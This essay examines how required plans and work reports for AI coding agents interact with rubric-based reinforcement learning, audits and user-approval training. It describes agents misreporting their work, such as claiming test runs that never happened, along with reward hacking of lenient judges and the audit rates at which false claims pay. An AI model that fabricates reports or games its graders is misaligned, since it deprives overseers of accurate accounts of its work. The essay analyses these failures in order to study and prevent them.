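# How mandated reporting formats shape what AI agents learn to optimize

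## What a mandated report is and how it reaches training

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through many steps. It edits files, runs commands, reads the results and continues from there. Coding agents now carry out long jobs unsupervised, and the companies that supply them often require them to report on their work. A reporting format is a required structure for such a report, whether an agent or a person writes it. Examples for people include trial registries for medical researchers, checklists for hospital staff, and model cards (standard documents that describe a released AI model) for AI developers.

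Coding agents most often have to produce three kinds of document. A plan, written before the work begins, lists the steps the agent intends to take. A code walkthrough explains what a piece of code or a code change does and why. A work report, written afterward, is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved.

All three appear in Antigravity, Google's platform for coding with agents. In a Google tutorial, a user asks for a conference website. The agent first writes an implementation plan, which the user can comment on or accept. It then keeps a task list and finishes with a "walkthrough", which serves as a work report and covers the completed features, validation results and instructions for use. Google said at the launch that the documents exist because "scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious". Anthropic goes further with the plan mode of its Claude agent. Claude cannot edit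 any file until an engineer accepts the plan, and a log records the plan, its revisions and who accepted it.

The underlying problem is that agents produce code faster than people can inspect it, as Morris (2026) points out in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*. A reviewer who insists on reading every line therefore becomes the bottleneck. Morris also describes designs, documentation and even code as "just a means to an end", the end being working software.

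### One small task

Suppose a public library's website charges a late fee on the day a book is due, which is a day too early. A librarian asks an agent to fix it. The agent's plan is to read the fee code, correct the date comparison, add a test for a book returned on its due date, and run all the tests. It then changes "on or after the due date" to "after the due date". In its walkthrough, it explains that the old comparison charged a fee for books returned on time. Its work report reads, "Fixed the early fee and added a test. All 43 tests pass."

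The job also leaves a work record, which consists of logged commands and their outputs, changed files, and test results. Here the record is one altered line, one new test and a log. Suppose the log contains no command that runs the tests. The last sentence of the report is then an unfaithful claim, a statement in a work report that the work records contradict or do not support. The fix may still be correct, but the librarian has no grounds for believing that it is.

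Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction using a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A transcript, in Anthropic's sense, is broader than a work record because it includes the agent's messages and reasoning as well as its tool calls. A careless grader can therefore mistake the agent's claim for evidence, since both are in the same file.

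### Reinforcement learning, rubrics and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The reward is the score that training pushes the model to increase. A judge is a model or person that scores outputs.

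For code, a set of tests can supply much of the score. Prose has no such test, so developers often turn to a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge applies to an output. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual arithmetic. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, the judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds of the output and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The reward is

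$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Positive weights go to things the output should have and negative weights to things it should not. A presence criterion is an item that an output meets by including something, such as a section or a disclaimer. An absence criterion is one that it meets by avoiding a fault, such as a false claim.

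A rubric for the library report might give 3 points for naming the cause of the fault, 2 for listing the changed files and 3 for reporting a passing test run, with a weight of −4 on claiming a result that no run produced. If the agent ran no tests and leaves testing out of the report, it scores (3 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.75. If it invents a passing result, its score depends on whether the judge checks the log. A judge that does gives (3 + 2 + 3)/12, about 0.67, which is slightly lower than the score for leaving testing out. A judge that reads only the report misses the false claim and gives 1.0. Training on the second judge's scores makes the agent more likely to invent the result next time.

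This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. The biases include favoring long answers, flattery and "self-certification", roughly a response's own assurance that it has met the requirements. Reward hacking happens when training raises the bias term instead of the quality. If we take the log-reading judge's 0.67 as the true quality in the library case, the other judge's bias is 0.33.

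Developers never observe true quality directly, so they have to estimate the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. Every 20 training steps, it grades the same responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A gap between the two scores that widens during training is the warning sign, since a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its scores by a constant. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth. If both judges read a work report without the log, they can agree on its score even when it describes a test run that never took place.

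### Three routes from a format to an agent

A format can influence an agent simply as an instruction in the prompt. The library's prompt might require every job to end with a report under four headings. The agent follows this instruction because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), so deleting it ends the format's influence.

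A model can also revise its work in response to a judge without learning anything lasting. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, one agent drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric vehicles. A grader then fetches every cited page, searches for the quoted words, checks that they support the claim and scores coverage against a seven-item checklist. It finds that the writer has cited a press-release exhibit where the task required a 10-K, the annual report that US companies file. The writer then finds the right document, which improves the brief but leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Pan and colleagues that feedback loops can still induce reward hacking within a session, even with no change to the weights.

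In the second route, developers score the document in training, and how they score it matters. *CoDA* (2025), which trains an agent to plan first and then execute, does this in two ways. One part of its reward is for correctly formatted tags around the plan, regardless of whether the final answer is right, so an empty plan in the right tags earns it. The reward for summaries is stricter because it requires the summary to contain the correct answer.

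The commercial developer Cursor also does this. It trains its coding model, Composer 2, with added rewards for communication and coding style, and with a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The penalty ties the to-do list to the work that follows, although an agent can avoid it by listing fewer items as well as by finishing them. Composer 2 also writes summaries for its own later use during long tasks, and the final reward for the whole task applies to these summaries too. A summary that leaves out critical information earns less reward because the work that depends on it goes badly, so no judge needs to rate the prose.

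The clearest example of training on work reports comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), on the coding agent Codex. In early tests, OpenAI gave Codex extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist, and Codex often claimed to have finished them. OpenAI then built training environments with key files missing or the wrong code in place. It penalised results inconsistent with the agent's actions and rewarded the agent for acknowledging what was missing. The rate at which the agent correctly said it could not complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85 on synthetic cases that closely resemble the training environments. The addendum gives no figure for the opposite error, giving up on a task that was possible.

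On the third route, people accept or reject the work based on the report, and their choices become training data, though nobody sets out to score the report itself. The simplest version of such training involves no report. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use programmers' decisions to accept or reject edits suggested by a system that handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply a similar method to a full agent. They turn users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

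GitHub announced a related policy of training AI models on interaction data from its Copilot assistant, effective April 24, 2026. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the data include outputs and user feedback, and individual users can opt out. The article also reports that earlier tests with data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts enterprise accounts.

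Suppose the librarian reads the closing report, finds it convincing and accepts the change without opening the log. The training data then records approval of everything the agent did, including its failure to run the tests. Nobody outside the companies can say how large this effect is in practice, and Jackson and colleagues do not separate users' reactions to the code from their reactions to the agent's message. They do report that Composer exploited gaps in the reward. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Approval data also played a part in a failure at OpenAI, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery, and it began withdrawing the update within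 three days.

Jackson and colleagues counter that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will notice when it does not work. They also expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, since users will be judging a finished result. Their argument is convincing where users try the result themselves. But the longer an agent works alone, the more its user may depend on the report to know what there is to try. And if a library fee goes wrong a month later, the feedback comes too late for a five-hour training cycle.

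A report affects what the model learns, and so how it later behaves in other jobs and for other users, only if developers score the report in training or train on people's choices. Developers who score reports can choose the criteria and give the judge the log, whereas training on people's choices rewards whatever each person happened to look at.

### Telling auditable work from performative compliance

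Work is auditable when a reviewer can check its claims against work records with reasonable effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for authorised people to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, which means logging tool calls, their parameters and outputs, and even the plans the agent rejected. *Auditable Agents* (2026) turns the requirement into five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

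The claim "All 43 tests pass" is ambiguous unless it specifies which version of the code was tested and whether a skipped test counts as a pass. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that someone must fix the scope, the records and the decision rule before the check, because otherwise people can reinterpret the claim to fit the results. It also distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness, since someone could delete a failed run and re-sign the shortened log with a valid signature. The paper derives its conditions from a formal model and does not test the method in practice.

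The words "at reasonable cost" matter too, because a complete log of 900 commands doesn't help a librarian who has ten minutes to read it. A good report works as an index to the log. OpenAI trains Codex to write reports this way, with links to the files it changed and the commands it ran.

Performative compliance means meeting a format's visible requirements without the substance they are meant to show. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a search tool, as the procedure requires, and then answers with a guess based on what it had already learned, so even the log contains the required step.

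One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the document would read differently if the work had not been done. An agent that had run nothing could still write "I tested the change thoroughly and everything passes". To write "42 tests passed and one was skipped because it needs a mail server; see line 212 of the log", it would have to invent the numbers, the skipped test and the line, and the librarian could find that out in seconds. So a claim passes if an agent that skipped the work would write something different, or something the record would show to be false. A developer could run this test by having a second agent write the report from the task description alone and asking a reader to pick out the real one.

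A plan is written before the work, so it cannot depend on the work, but it can depend on the reading that should come first. Anthropic's sample plan for a page that displays insurance claims notes that one system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the page must store results. Someone would be unlikely to write that without having looked. "Follow best practices and handle errors" could be written without any reading, because it fits any program. Walkthroughs fall somewhere in between, because a reviewer can check the account of what the code does against the code, but records seldom settle why the agent wrote it that way.

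The test applies only to the report and doesn't measure the quality of the work, since an agent can fix the fee properly and still write an empty report about it. A failed test also doesn't show intent, because the vagueness may not be deliberate.

Whether a required format makes work easier to check or becomes one more thing to optimize may depend on how the judge uses it, as well as on how the requirement is worded. Suppose every work report must cite the commands behind its claims. If the judge follows the citations, an agent loses reward for citing a command it never ran, but if the judge only counts them, the agent gains reward by adding more.

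## When filling in the form pays better than doing the work

Opening every citation takes a judge far longer than counting them, so some parts of an agent's work earn credit more reliably than others. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

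### Effort moves to the measured task

In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer has a noisy measure of the first and none of the second, and pays a rate $\alpha_1$ for each unit of measured performance. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, as when both use the same hours, a higher rate on the first draws effort from the second. The rate that serves the employer best is

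$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is how quickly the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly it rises with effort on the same task. The denominator adjusts for risk, where $r$ is the worker's dislike of uncertain pay and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measure. Suppose there is no noise, so the denominator is 1, and that $B_1 = 4$ and $B_2 = 5$. If the tasks do not interact, the best rate is 4. If $C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.4$, it falls to 4 − 5 × 0.4 = 2, although the employer values the measured task as much as before.

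Holmstrom and Milgrom give the extreme case of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily measure the completion date but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder can freely shift effort between detail and speed, any bonus for punctuality moves all the effort to speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, assuming the builder will do a fair amount of work without one.

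Suppose an agent has ten units of effort for the library job. A unit spent on the form (the headings, the summary, the list of changed files) earns 3 points. A unit spent on substance, such as checking whether other fee rules share the fault, earns 5 points, but only if the judge notices, which happens with probability $p$. A unit spent on substance therefore earns $5p$ points on average, and the form earns more whenever $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.5$, ten units earn 30 points on the form and an average of 25 on substance.

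The developer could make the judge more attentive or simply award fewer points for the form. At 2 points a unit, the threshold drops to 0.4 with no additional checking. Capping the form's total points works better. If the form can earn at most 6 points, the agent reaches the cap after two units and puts the other eight into substance at any $p$ above zero.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. They describe an agent's behavior as a blend of the judge's weights, with share $\lambda$, and the developer's real priorities, with share $1-\lambda$. A quality the judge measures gets the weight $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$, where $r$ is the judge's weight and $w$ the developer's. A quality the judge doesn't measure gets only $(1-\lambda)w$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, $r = 3$ and $w = 5$ for both qualities, the weights are 4 and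 2.5. They prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the qualities the judge doesn't measure.

The proof establishes the direction of the error, but its size depends on $\lambda$, which a developer would have to estimate by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. Wang and Huang also accept that the shortfall shrinks when one kind of effort improves both measured and unmeasured qualities. They expect it to grow as agents get more tools, because the number of pairwise interactions rises quickly (45 for ten tools, 190 for twenty) and evaluation budgets rarely keep up. They think a judge that scores the whole job wouldn't help, since it returns a single number. That argument is weak, because the reward in their own model is also a single number, summed over several qualities.

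### One claim about a skipped step

The agent also has to decide what to write. Suppose it has skipped the test run, and the required report has a line for it. It can write "done", for credit $C$, or "not done", for a smaller credit $H$. With probability $q$ an auditor checks the line, and a false "done" then brings a penalty $F$ in place of the credit. The false claim pays on average when

$$(1-q)\,C - qF > H, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q < \frac{C-H}{C+F}$$

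If audits catch only a share $d$ of false claims, $qd$ takes the place of $q$.

| Case | $C$ | $F$ | $H$ | $d$ | A false claim pays when $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Larger penalty | 1 | 7 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.1 |
| More credit for admitting it | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Weaker audits | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.5 |

In the starting case, a developer who audits a third of all reports still rewards false claims. Tripling the credit for an admission halves the auditing the developer needs, which is part of the argument for confessions, separate self-reports rewarded only for honesty. But $H$ can be too high. Suppose that running the tests lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, perhaps because the developer penalizes long runs. Doing the work and claiming it then earns 0.5, which is more than an admission worth 0.2 but less than one worth 0.6.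 At 0.6, the agent would learn to skip the tests and admit it.

Many tests of language models set both $H$ and $F$ to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Guessing then always has a better expected score than admitting uncertainty. This case differs a little from the skipped test, because the model is unsure whether its answer is true. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t = 0.75$ the formula gives a deduction of 3, although the paper prints 2. A model that is 80% sure then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if it answers, and one that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The same rule would suit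 an agent that has only half of a test log and must decide whether to report a pass.

A model may not learn to use a target it is given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method that put the target in the prompt, but models trained this way behaved the same regardless of the target. The paper proposes a new method to fix this.

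Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive nearly the same inequality and test it on agents. Their version gives no credit for an admission and adds the cost of writing each explanation. One agent, running on GPT-4.1, plays a trader who proposes deals, and another plays a risk manager who audits 30% of them. Ignoring writing costs and missed detections, a trader who gains 1 from a false claim and loses 2 if caught should make one whenever fewer than 33% of deals are audited, so at 30% a false claim is barely worthwhile. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, it is easily worthwhile. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 20%, so it is not worthwhile.

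The audit-failure rates in these three conditions were 0.20, 0.20 and 0.17. Bańka and Chudziak take this as evidence that audits remain effective under temptation, and suggest that a strategic trader may have claimed less to avoid detection. A simpler explanation is that the trader, which was not trained on the payoffs, barely responded to them.

### Audits that penalize true claims

Bańka and Chudziak assume that audits never reject a true claim, and leave noisy audits to future work. Real auditors make mistakes, for example when a log is incomplete or a test fails for reasons unrelated to the change. Let $f$ be the probability that an audit rejects a true "done". An agent that did the work and reports "done" then expects $C - qf(C+F)$. With $F = 7$, an audit of every report and $f = 0.1$, it expects 0.2, the same as it would earn by reporting "not done". With any larger penalty, it would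 earn more by reporting "not done" even though it had done the work.

Rare audits with large penalties are as hard on honest agents, on average, as frequent audits with small ones, if both are just strict enough to stop false claims from being worthwhile. At that audit rate, $q(C+F) = (C-H)/d$, so a true claim loses $f(C-H)/d$ on average, whatever the penalty. If $C = 1$, $H = 0.2$, $f = 0.1$ and $d = 0.8$, the loss is 0.1 whether the developer audits half the reports with $F = 1$ or one in eight with $F = 7$. The second policy requires fewer audits but concentrates the loss on fewer reports. To lower the average loss, the developer has to make audits more accurate or raise $H$. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines a related choice between detection and penalty, for honest applicants whom a classifier wrongly flags, and links it to the economics of law enforcement.

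When every audit costs something, an auditor can set a separate audit probability for each kind of report, as in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026). Checking "done" more often than "not done", or concentrating on the boldest claims, can go wrong even though it may seem natural, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*.

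In one setup, a language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A verifier replaces a part three times, counts how often the answer changes, and penalizes the rating by its squared difference from that frequency. Suppose replacing a part changes the answer half the time. Three trials can't produce a frequency of exactly one half, so an honest rating of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of about 0.083 each time the verifier checks it. If the verifier checks parts in proportion to their ratings, a part rated zero is never checked, so it incurs no penalty.

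If auditors check only what a report claims, an agent can reduce its risk by claiming less. A simulated agent that maximized its score rated 36.9% of the factors at zero for this reason. Adding a bonus for each factor reported made it exaggerate irrelevant factors instead. Spreading 10% of the existing audits across all factors, regardless of their ratings, brought truthful reporting to about 98%. The equivalent for work reports is to check some required steps whether or not the agent mentions them.

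Zhang and colleagues also offered five real language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed each option's expected payoff, the models switched almost completely from suppression to truthful reporting after the audit rule changed. They adapted far less when given only a description of the rule.

### What training does with these payoffs

That weak response is less reassuring for a model still in training, because training reinforces whichever sampled attempts score higher, whether or not the agent has worked out what raises its score. Suppose 100 attempts skip the tests, and five of the resulting reports say "done" only because reports often end that way. In the starting case with $q = 0.2$, those five score 0.6 on average, and the 95 that admit skipping the tests score 0.2 each. The update favors "done", even though no attempt involved any intent to deceive. Wang and Huang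 likewise claim only that agents behave as if they were maximizing.

However large the payoff for a false claim, it has no effect on training if no sampled attempt contains one. Similarly, a penalty usually has to be applied before an agent can learn from it, whereas a person may obey a rule after reading about the fine. With $F = 7$, auditing 12% of reports is enough according to the inequality. Yet if a batch contains five false claims, there is a 53% chance that none of them is audited (0.88 to the fifth power), and training on that batch rewards them. Over many batches, the penalties should outweigh these rewards, but a short training run may not have enough batches. Frequent audits with modest penalties give a steadier signal.

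Tasks may also compete less for effort than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples. A teacher can't spend the same hour on two tasks, but an agent with plenty of time and computing power can run every test and still write a full report. The tasks compete again when developers cap the length of a run or penalize each step. Developers can also do the equivalent of paying the builder a fixed price by requiring the report but leaving it out of the reward. The reward then doesn't directly strengthen or weaken the agent's existing reporting habits.

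### When nobody wants to look

So far we have treated $q$ as something a developer chooses by weighing costs. Sociologists offer another reason for it to be low. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations adopt many offices, programs and procedures because laws require them or professions and the public expect them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. These procedures often conflict with efficiency, so organizations let their staff's daily work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. People rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies also tend to accept credentials and stated goals at face value.

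In the multitask model, the employer wants to see the unmeasured task but can't, whereas under decoupling both sides have reasons not to look. A company might require work reports from its agents to satisfy customers or regulators, which the reports do as soon as they exist. Checking the logs takes more work and may reveal failures, so audits could stay rare even if they required little effort. This matters even if the agent has no interest in legitimacy, because a company that trains on unaudited reports rewards the agent for good reports even when they don't match the work.

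Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver. Audits also impose their own values, often harming the organization being audited. Critics said this account lacked a mechanism. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) presents Power's later model of the audit trail as an answer. In that model, set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, producing an audit trail shapes the dispositions of the people who produce it. This is almost literally true for an agent in training, because scores on its reports change the weights that produce its later reports.

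### The form as a reminder

A form can also improve the work by reminding someone of a step they would have forgotten. If the library's template has a line for test results, the agent may read it and run the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula represents this case with a negative $C_{12}$, meaning that effort on one task makes the other easier. With $C_{12}/C_{22} = -0.4$ and the earlier values, the best rate for the measured task rises from 4 to 6, so rewarding the form would be good policy.

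A template line that asks about tests can both remind an agent to run them and prompt it to claim falsely that it did. Without the line, an agent might forget the tests in 30 of 100 jobs and not mention them in its reports. With the line, it might run the tests in 20 of those jobs and falsely report them as done in the other 10. That leaves fewer untested jobs, but they are harder to spot, because a reader could have noticed that the original 30 reports didn't mention tests.

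A reminder should work the first time the format appears in a prompt, even without scoring, and should help most with steps that take little effort and are easy to forget. A template supplied at the start is more likely to work than a questionnaire at the end, because the agent can still act on it. If the agent instead shifts effort toward the form because the form earns reward, that shift should build up over training, and faster when the form carries more points. To separate the two effects, a developer could give two copies of an agent the same template from the start, score the template in training for only one of them, and compare how often each runs the tests.

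## What models learn when they are rewarded for listed items

Most experiments on scoring text item by item use models that answer questions, often about medicine, rather than agents that report on their work, but the scoring method is the same.

In a typical training round, the model writes several answers to one question, often eight or sixteen, and the judge scores each one against the rubric. If all the weights are positive, an answer's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

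The training algorithm, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training favors answers with a positive advantage.

Suppose a parent writes that a three-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age calls for urgent medical care. The rubric gives 4 points for saying so, and 2 points each for explaining how to take a temperature, listing warning signs and advising on feeding.

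| Answer | Items met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgent care | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| B | Temperature, warning signs, feeding | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| C | Feeding | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| D | Urgent care, temperature, warning signs | 0.8 | +1.34 |

Training rightly favors D, but it also favors B over A, although B leaves out what the parent most needs to know. This happens even though the judge has marked every item correctly.

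### What checklists do well

Developers use rubrics because specific questions are often easier to judge than overall quality. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) created checklists for 130,000 user instructions by having models produce answers of varying quality and asking a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and small programs helped check exact requirements, such as how often a letter appears. Training favored the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

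After checklist training, scores rose on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a user's requirements an answer meets, the model's score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same larger model as judge but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1%. Two ready-made reward models, which give each answer a single score, had mixed results. One beat the checklists by a wide margin on a general chat benchmark but made the model worse at following precise instructions.

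Even here, the model sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added to every checklist an item requiring a direct reply without off-topic material. Their training method may also have limited the damage, because it used pairs of answers sampled from the starting model. The model could not try a trick, earn reward for it and refine it over hundreds of steps, as models could in the studies that follow.

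### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each run, either a weak or a strong judge graded the answers to set the reward. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades did not affect the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

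Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the model gains credit on ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

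Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was for things the panel judged to be missing from the answers. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the models had 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

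Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of error the judge made. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge credited an answer that provided only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid. In the other 29%, it accepted a related claim, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

All three errors could easily occur with the library report. If a rubric asks the agent to name each failing test and explain the failure, the judge might accept the names alone. The judge might also take "I verified the fix" to mean that the agent ran the tests, or accept the result of one test when the rubric asked for the full set. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better judge makes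 the same kinds of mistakes less often.

The panel can be wrong too. The strong judge and the panel members all scored about 80 out of 100 when measured against the verdicts of human experts, so some of the 15–28% may be reasonable disagreement. That explanation doesn't fit the steep rise under the weak judge. The model trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

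### A judge that follows an incomplete rubric

The strong judge did not solve the problem either. The panel of three models compared the medical model's answers before and after training with that judge. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, it preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. It also made the answers 2.8 times as long.

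Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics list. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The multitask model predicts this shift of effort toward measured tasks. The shift may be hard to avoid, since a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead. Some presence criteria take almost no thought to meet. As *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out, a stock disclaimer satisfies an item such as advising the user to see a healthcare provider, and safety items of this kind made up 8.4% of the weight.

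The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, and each configuration had only one training run. The comparison without a rubric was also not entirely neutral, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list containing several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible but favor the untrained model's style.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with different models and judges. It measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's own detailed rubrics, and appropriateness, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the coverage of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made its answers four times as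 long. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. The untrained model also fell short, because its cautious answers missed most of the detailed requirements.

The paper attributes much of the problem to rewards that simply sum their items, because a model can then make up for missing the critical item by collecting easy ones, as answer B did. The researchers found support for this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

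The damage depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing, where judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model almost every time. The paper doesn't settle on a reason, but one possibility it raises is that models integrate new material into a piece of writing, whereas in other subjects they add it separately.

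### Changing how the items add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes "protocol-level rubrics", which sort the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

In the fever example, suppose urgent care, temperature and warning signs form one group worth 8 points, and feeding is worth 2 on its own. Answer D keeps its 0.8, while answer B drops from 0.6 to 0.2. But answer A, which gives only the urgent advice, drops from 0.4 to zero. Grouping makes it harder to make up for a missed decision with points from other items, but it doesn't reward a brief answer for getting that decision right.

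The paper tested several changes to the reward on the medical model:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

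The tighter limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped, so length alone does not explain the collapse. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score is much simpler than the full method and did about as well, but in science it recovered far less, so the careful rewriting of the groups seems to matter there. All of these versions remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward, and models trained with protocol-level rubrics still wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

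*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric unchanged but hides a random part of it, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria, at each training step. A model can satisfy a generic criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary. Dropout is meant to make such a trick earn reward only at some steps. Without dropout, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit.

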